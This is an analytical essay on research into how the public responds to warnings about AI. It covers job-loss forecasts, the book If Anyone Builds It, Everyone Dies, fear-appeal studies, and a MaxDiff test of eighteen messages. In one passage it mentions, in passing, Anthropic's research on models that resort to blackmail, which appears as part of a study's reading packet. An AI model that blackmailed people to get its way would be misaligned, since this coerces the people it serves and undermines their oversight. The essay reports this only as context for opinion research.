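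The petitions are a better test of mobilisation, and they support the paper's subtitle, "Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential", for two of the three speeches. People who read the optimistic speech became less willing to sign, mostly because fewer chose the pessimistic petition. This makes sense, since someone who has just been told that AI will turn out well has less reason to petition. The balanced speech made people more likely to want intervention but less likely to sign any petition, perhaps because a politician who calls the future uncertain gives them no clear cause to join. The pessimistic speech, the one most like Amodei's warning, neither reduced people's willingness to sign nor detectably increased it.

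The pessimistic speech did raise willingness to sign a petition in some groups, by 6.7 points among people over 65 and by 5.1 points among people not in work, education or training. These groups must overlap heavily, since many people over 65 have retired. Battiston and colleagues looked at many groups, and chance would produce a few such results. But if these effects are real, the warning about job loss best mobilised people without jobs. This fits their finding that none of the speeches made people think they were more likely to lose their own job. Political scientists call such concern sociotropic, meaning that it is about the state of the country rather than oneself.

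Almost 43% of all participants said they intended to sign a petition. At the end of the survey, they could follow a link to the one they had chosen, but only 320 people signed. That is about 3% of the sample, or roughly one in fifteen of those who had said they would. Of those who signed, 52% signed the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one.

This drop partly reflects how the survey worked. Battiston and colleagues had wanted to show the link when people chose a petition, but the polling company didn't allow it, so the link appeared only on the last screen, when many people probably just wanted to finish. Signing on a public website also means giving a name. A rate of 3% is quite a lot for a petition people had first heard of a few minutes earlier. Battiston and colleagues calculate that the same rate across the whole US population would produce 6.8 million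 signatures, though that assumes every American could be shown the petition.

A bigger limitation is that the researchers couldn't tell which speech the 320 people had read. The table shows effects on what people said they would do, and fourteen in fifteen of those who said they would sign never did. So the experiment can't show whether a warning about jobs raises or lowers the number of signatures.

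The effects did not last either. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the same people again and found no difference between the groups in whether they wanted politicians to intervene. People were never likely to keep thinking about a single speech for long when an American presidential election and the collapse of a German government followed it. Repeated warnings from many sources might do more, but no experiment has tested that.

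Battiston and colleagues think their results help explain why parties avoid the subject. Parties tend to look for issues that divide voters and bring their own side out to vote, and AI does neither very well, since people who hear a speech about it move towards the middle. *AI labor politics* cites earlier research with a similar result, in which regions that adopted industrial robots moved towards the far right and economic nationalism, but workers there did not turn against the machines. People who lose out to technology may well become angry without blaming it, and a party that wants their votes may do better by talking about immigration or trade.

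*The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, a May 2026 essay, reports that AI was still not among Americans' top 20 issues, though by January it had been rising in importance faster than any other issue. It distinguishes negative feeling from backlash, which requires demands for specific and punitive policies, and argues that the United States was not close to a backlash.

### Employment up to 2026

Amodei's forecast, unlike forecasts of extinction, can be compared with official statistics. The best-known comparison came from his own company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay based on 18 months of the company's research, concluding that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared the essay with Amodei's warnings. In June,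 a month into the period covered by Amodei's forecast, the unemployment rate was 4.2%, and there were about as many job openings as unemployed workers. Unemployment had not risen more among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude can automate than among other workers.

McCrory's explanation is that AI's abilities are "stubbornly jagged". The US government's catalogue of occupations lists the tasks in each job, and he found no job in which people use Claude for all of them. Someone still has to do the remaining tasks, direct the system and catch its mistakes. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year, but he acknowledged that the outcome could be very different if AI began to automate innovation.

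In the NBER paper, Hartley and colleagues used a score for how much of each occupation's work a language model could speed up. They compared high-scoring and low-scoring occupations before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. If AI were destroying jobs, the high-scoring occupations should have done worse than the others after the release. To make the results easier to understand, they converted the scores into the share of workers they would expect to use AI in each occupation.

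Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. Where this expected share was ten percentage points higher, job advertisements fell by 2.7% relative to other occupations, and the share of workers who became unemployed each month rose by 0.14 points, from a base of about 1.1%. They say that their results rule out anything close to the mass displacement that people fear. This is fair for the economy as a whole, but the data are also compatible with a fall of 8% in advertisements, or a rise of a third in the monthly rate at which workers become unemployed, and either would matter a great deal to the people concerned.

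Their analysis gave a different answer when they replaced their score with one built by McCrory and a colleague at Anthropic. In that version, advertisements fell by a statistically significant 11% for every ten points of expected use. Hartley and colleagues are reluctant to trust this result because Anthropic's score depends largely on where people already use AI. Companies in trouble may adopt AI to save money, in which case the trouble would have caused both the AI use and the fall in hiring. That is a good reason for caution, though it doesn't prove that AI had no effect.

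The paper also can't test Amodei's forecast directly. Its figures on job advertisements end in February 2025, three months before the interview, and its layoff figures end in November 2025, six months before the period his forecast covers. Neither set separates junior jobs from senior ones. An employer who stops hiring graduates but keeps existing staff lays nobody off, and a graduate who can't find a first job hasn't moved from employment to unemployment. If the losses begin as Axios described, with employers not creating or refilling posts, they would show up last in layoff figures.

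Studies that look at young workers separately are less reassuring. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, found that employment had fallen among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. McCrory accepts that companies have become slower to hire young people for such jobs. So by mid-2026 there was some evidence for the forecast loss of entry-level jobs, though on a much smaller scale than the half predicted, and none for the forecast of unemployment of 10% or more.

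### The price of a date

Amodei has changed his account several times. In November 2025 he repeated the forecast on *60 Minutes*, and in a January 2026 essay he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". In May 2026, as the period covered by his forecast began, he said that if AI does 90% of a job, people will do the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. He linked this to the Jevons paradox, in which something becomes cheaper to produce and people use so much more of it that the total effort spent on it grows. By June he was again warning that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology" and calling for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

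Amodei's statements don't strictly contradict one another, and it is sensible to change one's mind when the evidence changes. As Lichtenberg notes, the Jevons paradox needs time to work, and Amodei has always said that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies. But an ordinary newspaper reader would have trouble saying what he now predicts, and could learn from the same article that his company's own economist sees no sign of the job loss he warned about.

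The forecast can't be proved wrong before May 2030, and because it only says what "could" happen, it can't really be proved wrong even then. But the public will probably remember "half of all entry-level jobs" and "one to five years", and forget the "could". Each month's employment figures help keep AI and jobs in the news, but they also give critics a chance to say that the bloodbath hasn't come.

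False alarms may lead people to ignore later warnings. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in parts of the United States where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false, probably because people there had stopped taking shelter. The comparison with AI is loose. People hear many tornado warnings and can check the weather themselves, whereas a forecast about the job market plays out once, over years. People may also suspect AI companies of wanting the job losses they predict, but they have little reason to suspect the weather service of wanting a tornado.

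Amodei, by contrast, sells the technology he warns about, and he promoted it on stage the day of the interview. He said critics reply, "You're just hyping it up," and he answered that they should ask themselves what happens if the warnings are right. He can also point out that a tax on AI companies would cost him money. But if unemployment is still low in 2030, his critics will have a better case against his credibility, because he will seem either less well informed than he claimed or less honest.

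Two days after the interview, Axios' *Ready or not, AI is starting to replace people* (2025) described chief executives who were already cutting staff because they expected AI to do the work soon. Some companies had to reverse those cuts. If the forecast is wrong, executives who acted on it will also have disrupted their businesses and put people out of work unnecessarily.

A near date seems a poor way to get attention, since it added no detectable concern in Menon and Zhang's experiment and gives critics something to check. But a government that wants to set up wage insurance needs to know whether it has two years or twenty, and a forecaster who expects the losses by 2030 would mislead people by leaving that out. Stating a probability would have helped. If Amodei had said there was a one in four chance of 10% unemployment by 2030, the public could see low unemployment that year as the outcome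 he had thought more likely, although newspapers might well have left the probability out of the headline.

If the predicted job losses don't happen, warnings about extinction might also lose credibility, because many of the same people give both. Amodei is one of them, and in September 2026 he called for a slowdown in AI development. Someone who decides in 2030 that Amodei was wrong about jobs may see no reason to believe him about extinction. If the jobs do disappear, the same person may start to take the extinction warning seriously. No experiment has tested either possibility.

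## If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the effect of dire messages

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published on 16 September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill every person on Earth. This was a stronger claim than Amodei's that AI "could" take half of all entry-level office jobs. Research on frightening messages gives little support to the common objection that they usually backfire because people dismiss them or lose hope. Such messages work better when people can see something to do about the danger. The few studies of extinction arguments found shifts in opinion ranging from tiny to moderate, and none checked whether the shifts lasted.

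### The case for bluntness

Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI worked mainly on how to build superintelligence safely until about 2022, and since then has mainly tried to persuade people not to build it yet.

In MIRI's May 2024 communications strategy, its communications manager gave three reasons for rejecting advice from several people to be more diplomatic and save up credibility. First, other organisations were already taking the pragmatic approach, often while privately agreeing with MIRI, so hardly anyone was being blunt with the public. Second, audiences were numb to ordinary political talk and knew when someone was manipulating them. Third, MIRI wanted governments to halt the most advanced AI development worldwide, and thought they would do so only if they understood that the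 alternative was death.

The organisers of the 2023 statement had hoped to bring extinction further into the Overton window. MIRI wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the window, and accepted that some people would stop inviting it to meetings as a result. In the same document, MIRI said it planned a short book for general readers and a longer online reference for details the book would have to omit.

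Soares developed the third reason in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, which he wrote about two and a half months before the book came out. His example was SB 1047, the California bill on catastrophic AI risks that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The bill as passed mostly required AI companies to file annual safety reports, and Soares thought politicians understood it as ordinary regulation of a young industry. He argued that people who believed everybody was about to die would hardly ask for annual reports, so the mild request made the warning look "fishy". A friend who had helped write the bill thought instead that it might have become law if it had been slightly less controversial. Soares admitted that the veto was consistent with both views.

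He also argued that listeners will treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. At a dinner with an elected official, he had encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern anyone raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a greater worry was superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years. One dinner is weak evidence, but it illustrates how people can soften a message unnecessarily.

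Soares's main evidence was the praise he had collected for the book. He and Yudkowsky approached about seven national security professionals, of whom five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Most people who worked in AI declined to comment, as did most elected officials, and no member of Congress who praised the book in private had been willing to do so in public. These responses are reasonable evidence that bluntness doesn't repel everyone in Washington. They also suggest that a politician can accept the argument and still think it risky to endorse it publicly.

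### Sales and reviews

The book reached seventh place on the *New York Times* list for print and electronic nonfiction and eighth for hardcover nonfiction, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*, a post on the forum LessWrong. These ranks partly reflect supporters' advance orders, which count towards first-week sales and therefore towards the list. Soares had asked supporters to order early for this reason in the announcement *Eliezer and I wrote a book*. The strong first week is therefore better evidence that MIRI had a loyal following than that the title attracted new people.

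The publicity reached many more people than the bestseller list alone would suggest. MIRI (2025) listed CNN, ABC, CBS and *The Ezra Klein Show* among the authors' interviews, and named admirers as different as Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair. In its fundraising appeal that December, MIRI (2025) reported that the authors' appearances had received millions of views, although the book had cost far more to produce and promote than it earned. MIRI hoped to raise $4.4 million from donors and received just over $1.8 million. It had not run a fundraiser for six years, so it is hard to know what it would have raised without the book.

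In January 2026 Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in Congress, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) recalled in a post for its first anniversary. All this is evidence that the book drew attention, but it is unclear whether the book made the public more concerned, because no pollster asked the same people about extinction before and after publication. In the Clearer Thinking survey, a month after publication, superintelligence ranked well below job loss.

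Reviewers disagreed about the book. Stephen Marche of the *New York Times* compared it to a Scientology manual, according to Wikipedia's article *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Transformer's *Book Review* concluded that it was not a masterpiece that "jolts everyone awake". In *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier found it more accessible than Yudkowsky and Soares's earlier writing but much less coherent. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, praised the prose but listed three questions the book had not settled: how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

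Most of these critics argued about whether the claim was true. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* insisted that this was the only question that mattered, given the book's claim. A hostile review of this kind is a partial success for a campaigner who wants extinction discussed as a serious possibility.

Yudkowsky's record was easier to criticize. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) points out that he once predicted that nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". The review adds that a serial doom-monger can still be right. That is true, but a reader without the time to check the argument has to judge the person making it. Unlike Amodei's forecast about jobs, the book's central claim has no date, so humanity's continued survival doesn't count against it. Soares later gave a timeframe. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t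 added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he put the chance that humanity has less than ten years left at more than 50%.

Jeremy Williams, who writes about the environment, is the kind of reader campaigners worry about losing. In *Book review* (2026) he recalls thinking the book's title so hyperbolic that he left his free copy unread. He eventually read it because people he respected kept recommending it. He found its explanation of how companies train AI useful, but not its certainty that everyone would die, and he thought that books like this polarise the debate. MIRI had similarly noticed that people were more receptive when they heard about the danger through sources they already trusted.

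Other people laugh. In November 2026 the blogger Alex Wennerberg wrote that he had amused the audience at a book talk by asking why campaigners on extinction and opponents of data centres seemed so disconnected. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, he partly blames the way AI researchers talk. One had mentioned a chance of human extinction above 10% as if it were a fun fact, and another had obscured a similar warning with dry qualifications. Wennerberg thought that protesters whose posters read "AI will kill us all" at least made the point clearly. This supports Soares's view that people judge a warning partly by whether the speaker seems to mean it, although such posters evidently hadn't kept the audience from laughing.

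### A threat and something to do about it

The other objection is that a message this dire paralyses the people who believe it. Psychologists have studied the question since at least 1953, when Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high-school pupils one of three talks on dental hygiene. The mildest talk hardly mentioned the consequences of neglect, while the most frightening included pictures of diseased mouths. A week later, the pupils who heard the mildest talk had improved their habits the most, and those who heard the most frightening one had improved the least. Since then, campaigners have worried about frightening people too much.

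A later experiment suggested a different explanation. In *Effects of Fear and Specificity of Recommendation upon Attitudes and Behavior* (1965), Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students a more or less frightening version of a booklet about tetanus. Only 3% of those given the booklet alone went for a vaccination, compared with 28% of those who also got a campus map and a request to plan a time for the visit. How frightening the booklet was made no difference to who went. Nearly all the students must have known where the health centre was, so the map probably helped by turning their intention to get vaccinated into a specific plan.

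In *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* (1992), the communication researcher Kim Witte combined such results into a model of how people respond to fear appeals, messages that try to persuade by describing a threat. People first ask how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems trivial or remote, they stop paying attention. If it frightens them, they ask whether the proposed remedy would work and whether they could carry it out. If they answer yes to both, they try to deal with the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear by denying the threat, avoiding the subject or deciding that the speaker is manipulating them.

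By this model, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* conveys severity as strongly as possible, and a reader who accepts the argument can't think herself exempt. It is weaker on the remedy, which for Yudkowsky and Soares is an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. Williams thought their confidence disappeared when they had to say how to bring this about, which is a little unfair, since they published a draft treaty on the book's website. But only governments can sign a treaty. In its 2024 strategy, MIRI asked supporters to talk to friends and family, share its material and vote with the danger in mind, and it ruled out investing in protests. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, people rated ordinary citizens as the group least able to reduce extinction risk. Someone who fears for her job can at least learn a new skill or join a union, whether or not that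 would save her job.

The largest review of the evidence found frightening messages more effective than Witte's model would suggest. In *Appealing to Fear*, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined 248 samples with more than 27,000 people. Each study compared people who received a fear appeal with people who received a milder message or none, and measured their attitudes, intentions or behaviour. On average, the fear appeal moved people 0.29 standard deviations in the intended direction. If we picked one person from each group at random, the one who had received the fear appeal would be further in that direction about 58% of the time.

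Messages that told people they could carry out the remedy, or that it would work, had about twice the effect of those that didn't (effect sizes of 0.43 and 0.21). Messages without that assurance still helped a little, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions in which fear appeals reliably backfired. They also found larger effects for messages recommending a one-time action, such as a vaccination, than for those recommending a lasting change of habit. A campaigner might take this as a reason to ask people for a single action, such as phoning a senator.

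These averages combine what people thought with what they did, but a campaign ultimately needs to change behaviour. *Threatening Communication* (Gjalt-Jorn Peters, Robert Ruiter and Gerjo Kok, 2013), a narrower analysis, was less encouraging. It included only experiments that varied both the threat and the remedy and then measured behaviour. Only six qualified, which is a small number, and in those a greater threat changed behaviour only when people also had a remedy they believed they could use.

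Almost all of this research is about health, where the remedy is usually something a person can do alone, such as stopping smoking or using a condom. People can't protect themselves from a superintelligence by acting alone. The figure of 0.29 is therefore a poor guide to the effect of an extinction message, and is probably too high if the outcome is action.

### Dire warnings about the climate

Climate change is a closer comparison, because its remedies are also political and no individual's contribution makes much difference. The best-known evidence that dire messages backfire comes from *Apocalypse Soon?* (2011) by Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer. They argued that many people need to believe the world is just, and that a future in which innocent children suffer contradicts this belief. Such people can protect the belief by deciding that the warning is false.

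In Feinberg and Willer's first experiment, 97 Berkeley students read an article about global warming. Both versions opened the same way, but one ended with the devastation to come and the other with ways people might prevent it. Among students who believed strongly in a just world, the dire version increased scepticism about global warming. The hopeful version reduced scepticism regardless of that belief. In the second experiment, 45 people watched a frightening video after being prompted to think of the world as either just or unjust. Those prompted to think of it as just became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions than the others.

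Both samples were small, and large samples are needed to detect an effect that depends on a personality trait. The two endings also differed in content as well as tone, because only one group learned about solutions. The experiment may therefore have shown mainly that a threat works better with a remedy, as Witte would have predicted. If so, Yudkowsky and Soares could make their warning about superintelligence as dire as they wanted without weakening its effect, provided that readers finished the book believing the treaty could work.

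Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding's *A Cautionary Note About Messages of Hope* (2016) found that an optimistic message about progress on carbon emissions was less effective at motivating people to act than a pessimistic one, because it made them feel less at risk and less distressed.

The most extensive test of dire messages about the climate is *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024). Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues compared eleven approaches among 59,440 people in 63 countries. One approach was a text in the "doom and gloom" style of much news coverage. Another was meant to make climate change feel closer, and a third had people write a letter to a member of a future generation. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share climate information on social media, and effort to help the climate.

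To measure effort, the researchers gave people the tedious task of picking out certain numbers from long lists. For every page completed, they paid an organisation to plant a tree. People could stop whenever they liked.

The doom-laden text raised willingness to share by about 12%, more than any other approach. Making the problem feel closer worked best for belief and writing the letter worked best for policy support, but both gains were under 3%. None of the eleven approaches made people plant more trees, and several made them plant fewer. Fatigue may explain part of this, because participants had already spent time and patience reading or writing about the climate before the task began. Still, if fear had motivated people much to act, the effect should have been visible in a sample this large.

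The experiment suggests that a frightening message can spread very well but do little to get people to do anything that takes much effort. The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* looks similar so far, with millions of views and a disappointing fundraiser, though donations to one institute are a narrow measure of action. The experiment doesn't refute Feinberg and Willer, because it didn't test whether a belief in a just world makes people resist bad news.

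### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Soares spoke about the book for roughly 13 minutes to some 180 people at Harvard. Greg Kestin, a physicist at the university, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for example that language models learn from human writing and may therefore understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience anonymously before and after, and could match the two sets of answers for 89 people.

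For the main question, respondents estimated the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%. Respondents chose from seven ranges, and these figures are the midpoints of neighbouring ones (40–60% and 60–80%), so a few people moving up one range can shift the median by 20 points. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents gave the same answer both times. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement on extinction rose from 73% to 85%.

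How much people's views changed depended on how much they had already heard about the subject. The table omits the one person who had heard nothing.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| Moderate | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

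The groups had started with similar estimates, so the experts' answers had room to rise. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to appreciate the counterarguments. The experts may also have heard all the arguments before. Only two of them changed their answers, so there is little to explain.

Before Soares spoke, the audience's estimate was already ten times the 5% median that AI specialists gave when researchers asked them a similar question in 2023. People who attend a talk on why everyone will die are probably more open to the idea than people who don't. Also, 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results exaggerate the talk's effect.

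There was also no comparison group, and people who have just applauded a speaker may want to agree with him, even anonymously. But politeness alone wouldn't easily explain why newcomers moved so much more than people who knew the arguments well. Most likely, an hour of argument and discussion persuaded some interested newcomers. Its effect on uninterested newcomers, who make up most of the public, is unknown.

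### Arguments on a page

People who read a few sentences online change their views much less. In 2024 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested short written arguments on about 570 Americans in four polls, the main one with 500 people. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* sets out the arguments in steps. One is that people will build AI systems whose goals conflict with human welfare. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one argument, and estimated it again.

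In the main poll reported in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, 65% of people did not change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3%. The report calls the study "small and scrappy". The polls included an eleventh argument as a control. The researchers introduced it as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but it argued only that AI might contribute a great deal to music. People found it more compelling than most of the genuine arguments, although it was among the worst at raising their estimates. One participant rated an argument four out of five but lowered their estimate from 26% to zero. Because answers were this inconsistent, a difference of one or two points between arguments means little.

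The most effective arguments were about familiar human processes getting out of hand, such as people using dangerous tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about AI systems as a new and hostile kind of agent, which are closer to the book's, were less effective. The argument from expert opinion did worst, probably because, as a reader of the post suggested, it cited experts who put the risk at around 5%, while participants' initial estimates averaged 24%. The argument could therefore have reassured participants who were more worried than the experts.

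In the first poll, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument. Of the 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimate and 7 raised it. When the researchers removed the counterarguments from later polls, estimates rose slightly overall. At Harvard, newcomers moved towards Soares even though Kestin raised objections throughout, perhaps because Soares was there to answer them. If so, plain speech about extinction works better in a long interview than in a headline with a sceptical expert quoted underneath, but the two audiences were too different to be sure.

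A much more encouraging result comes from Wilson, in *Effective AI Outreach*, where 79% of 100 people said they had become more concerned about catastrophic risks after reading a short text for about three minutes. But Wilson only asked them afterwards whether the text had made them more concerned, without measuring their concern beforehand, and four of the five possible answers were "no change" or some degree of "more". Twenty participants were his friends and relatives. AI Impacts asked people for an estimate twice and found that only a fifth raised it, so most of the gap between the two studies probably comes from how the question was asked. A story about gradually losing control of AI did best of Wilson's four texts, though the differences between them could easily be due to chance.

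The most careful of these studies, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what people think of it. To check that reading could change opinions at all in one sitting, the researchers added a group that read a "Doomsday" packet, seven or eight pages of excerpts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on models that resort to blackmail. Participants had no background in computer science, and the researchers excluded anyone who did badly on a reading test, which left 97 people.

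These people became clearly more negative about AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues measure the strength of the evidence with a Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the data would be if opinion had changed than if it had not. The factor was about 147,000 for a change in views on AI's effect on society and 37 for a loss of confidence in safety testing. The second result is less secure because people answered different questions about testing before and after the reading.

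The result was inconclusive on whether humans might lose control of AI, the question closest to extinction. Agreement fell by 0.14 points on a five-point scale, but the questions had again changed. Before reading, people rated mild statements, such as that AI can influence opinions, and afterwards they rated stronger ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn AI off. A fairer comparison is with the groups that read neutral articles. Their agreement fell by 0.29 and 0.41 points after articles on language models, and by about 0.7 after articles on recommendation systems. The Doomsday readers therefore probably did become more worried about control than they would otherwise have been, and their agreement probably fell only because the later statements were harder to agree with.

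Their views on whether AI would replace doctors, teachers and other experts did not change (the evidence favoured no change by a factor of 7 to 1). As in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, a warning about catastrophe did not distract people from a nearer danger or make them much more alert to it. But people can believe that AI will be as good as a doctor without worrying about unemployment.

None of these studies compared a warning about extinction with one about jobs, as Trippenbach and colleagues did in a message test where extinction came last. All of them measured opinion immediately after people had read or listened, and such effects can fade. The effect of the political speeches about AI and jobs that Battiston and colleagues tested had vanished within two months. A book takes hours to read and might leave a more lasting impression, but nobody has published an experiment on If Anyone Builds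 It, Everyone Dies. One wouldn't be difficult to run. Yudkowsky and Soares gave away 1,000 electronic copies on the book's first anniversary, and they could have tested whether it changed minds by taking more requests than they had copies, choosing the recipients at random and surveying everyone who had asked for one six months later.

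## A ranking test of eighteen messages

In October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared eighteen short warnings about AI. They found the warnings about jobs the most compelling and those about extinction the least. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, concluded that campaigners should not lead with extinction. The ranking is good evidence that people preferred these particular messages about jobs, but weak evidence that warnings of extinction fail, because some theme had to come last and the researchers did not measure whether any message changed what people did.

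### Choosing the best and worst of four

Trippenbach and colleagues wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They kept the messages similar in length but varied the tactics, which included describing a risk, telling a story and appealing to what other people think. On 20 and 21 October they showed the messages to people from five online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 presidential vote.

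Each person answered fifteen questions. Each question showed four of the eighteen messages, chosen at random, and the person picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. Market researchers call this technique MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. They like it because people who rate messages one at a time tend to give most of them high marks, and because picking two out of four is much easier than putting eighteen in order.

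If someone sees messages A, B, C and D and picks A as best and D as worst, we know that she prefers A to the other three and prefers both B and C to D. Her two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, leaving only the order of B and C unknown.

The respondents answered 15,945 questions with four messages in each, for a total of 63,780 showings, or about 3,540 per message. People might pick a hypothetical message, such as "Your employer is already pricing your replacement," as best in 1,239 of its 3,540 showings (35%), as worst in 531 (15%), and as neither in the other 1,770. The simplest score is the percentage of best picks minus the percentage of worst picks, which here is +20. A message that people pick as best and worst equally often scores zero. Trippenbach and colleagues seem to have used a similar scale, since they interpret an average of zero this way.

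With 3,540 showings, chance would move such a score by only about two points in either direction, or somewhat more because each person judges the same message three or four times. In a subgroup of 100 people, the margin of error would be at least seven points. The overall ranking is therefore much more reliable than the rankings by age group.

### Why some theme has to come last

Each question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the two totals are equal across all eighteen messages and the scores average zero. If the messages about jobs score well above zero, other messages have to score below it, however persuasive they are.

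Suppose that 40% of readers in one country would sign a petition after reading a message about jobs, and 30% after reading one about extinction. In a second country, the figures are 4% and 3%. MaxDiff would rank jobs above extinction in both countries, and could easily produce the same scores. But a campaigner would be happy to use either message in the first country, and would probably look for a new one in the second.

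Each message's score also depends on which other messages are in the test. If the researchers had replaced the three messages about jobs with three about the price of computer chips, the extinction messages would probably have won more comparisons and scored higher, without anyone changing their mind about extinction.

Market researchers have a partial remedy called anchored MaxDiff. They also ask whether any of the messages on the screen would make the person act at all. The answers give the scores a fixed point, so a message can rank last and still count as effective. Trippenbach and colleagues describe only asking people to choose the best and worst messages.

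Their summary of other polls suggests that the missing fixed point matters. They write that around 60% of people say they are concerned about losing control of AI, and that this figure has held steady. In the Seismic Foundation's survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about AI and jobs. Loss of control is not the same as extinction, and the questions differed, but these figures give no sign that the public is indifferent to the larger danger. People say they are worried about both when they can, and the ranking shows which they pick when they have to choose.

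### The order of the themes

Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second, while those about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People picked the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as worst more often than as best, and existential risk had the lowest score. The three messages about children had the most consistent scores, so the theme seems to work however it is worded. For both jobs and children, messages that described a risk did better than messages that used other tactics.

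Trippenbach and colleagues explain the order by how concrete and immediate each danger is. This fits the top and bottom of the ranking better than the middle. Messages about nuclear and biological weapons did better than those about inequality and mental health, which are part of ordinary life, even though hardly any American has experienced a nuclear or biological attack. The researchers think worries about global security raised the weapons scores, and note that the test ran days before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear missile heading for the United States. If they are right, a frightening story in the news or on television can make up for a lack of personal experience, and the low rank of extinction in October 2025 might not last.

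Mental health did badly largely because of one message: "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Each theme's score is the average of three messages, and the other two in this theme averaged zero. This message may have failed because it describes one person's strange experience without naming anyone to blame or anything to demand.

This result calls for caution about every theme in the test. With a different third message, mental health might have ranked in the middle, and Trippenbach and colleagues accept that it could do well with some groups. Extinction also had only three messages. A writer could present it as a machine that nobody can switch off, a few companies gambling with everyone's lives, or a world without grandchildren, and there's no reason to expect these to score alike. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that theme matters more than tactics.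 The consistent scores for children support that claim, but the mental health result is evidence against it.

Preferences also varied between groups. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to the messages about children and jobs, perhaps with their grandchildren in mind. Women liked the messages about children more than men did. People aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to the messages about inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. The messages about weapons appealed mainly to the oldest respondents and to people who had voted for Donald Trump. People without children still ranked the theme of children second, which is some evidence against the idea that a warning has to concern the listener's own life.

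Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. The paper's abstract is therefore wrong to call it the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The fourth place may be due to chance, since there can't have been many respondents of that age. It is still a little surprising, because in June 2023 this age group was the most likely to disagree with the statement on extinction. They may doubt that AI will kill everyone and still find the theme more compelling than some of the others.

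### Whether extinction should lead a campaign

From this ranking and the psychological theories discussed earlier, Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a popular movement about catastrophic risks would be difficult to build "or even counterproductive". The test can't show that a movement would be counterproductive. To find out whether a message is counterproductive, researchers have to compare people who have read it with people who haven't. The paper presents the test as "experimental validation", but the test had no control group, and everyone read a mixture of messages from all six themes.

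The test also recorded only which message respondents said would be most likely to move them, and gave them no way to act, such as a petition to sign or a number to call. People may not know what would move them, and they often don't do what they say they will. In Battiston and colleagues' experiment with political speeches, only about one in fifteen of those who said they would sign a petition did so. The share who fail to follow through may be the same for every theme, in which case the ranking would still hold. But someone might choose the message about jobs because it seems the most reasonable, and then do nothing because it doesn't frighten them enough.

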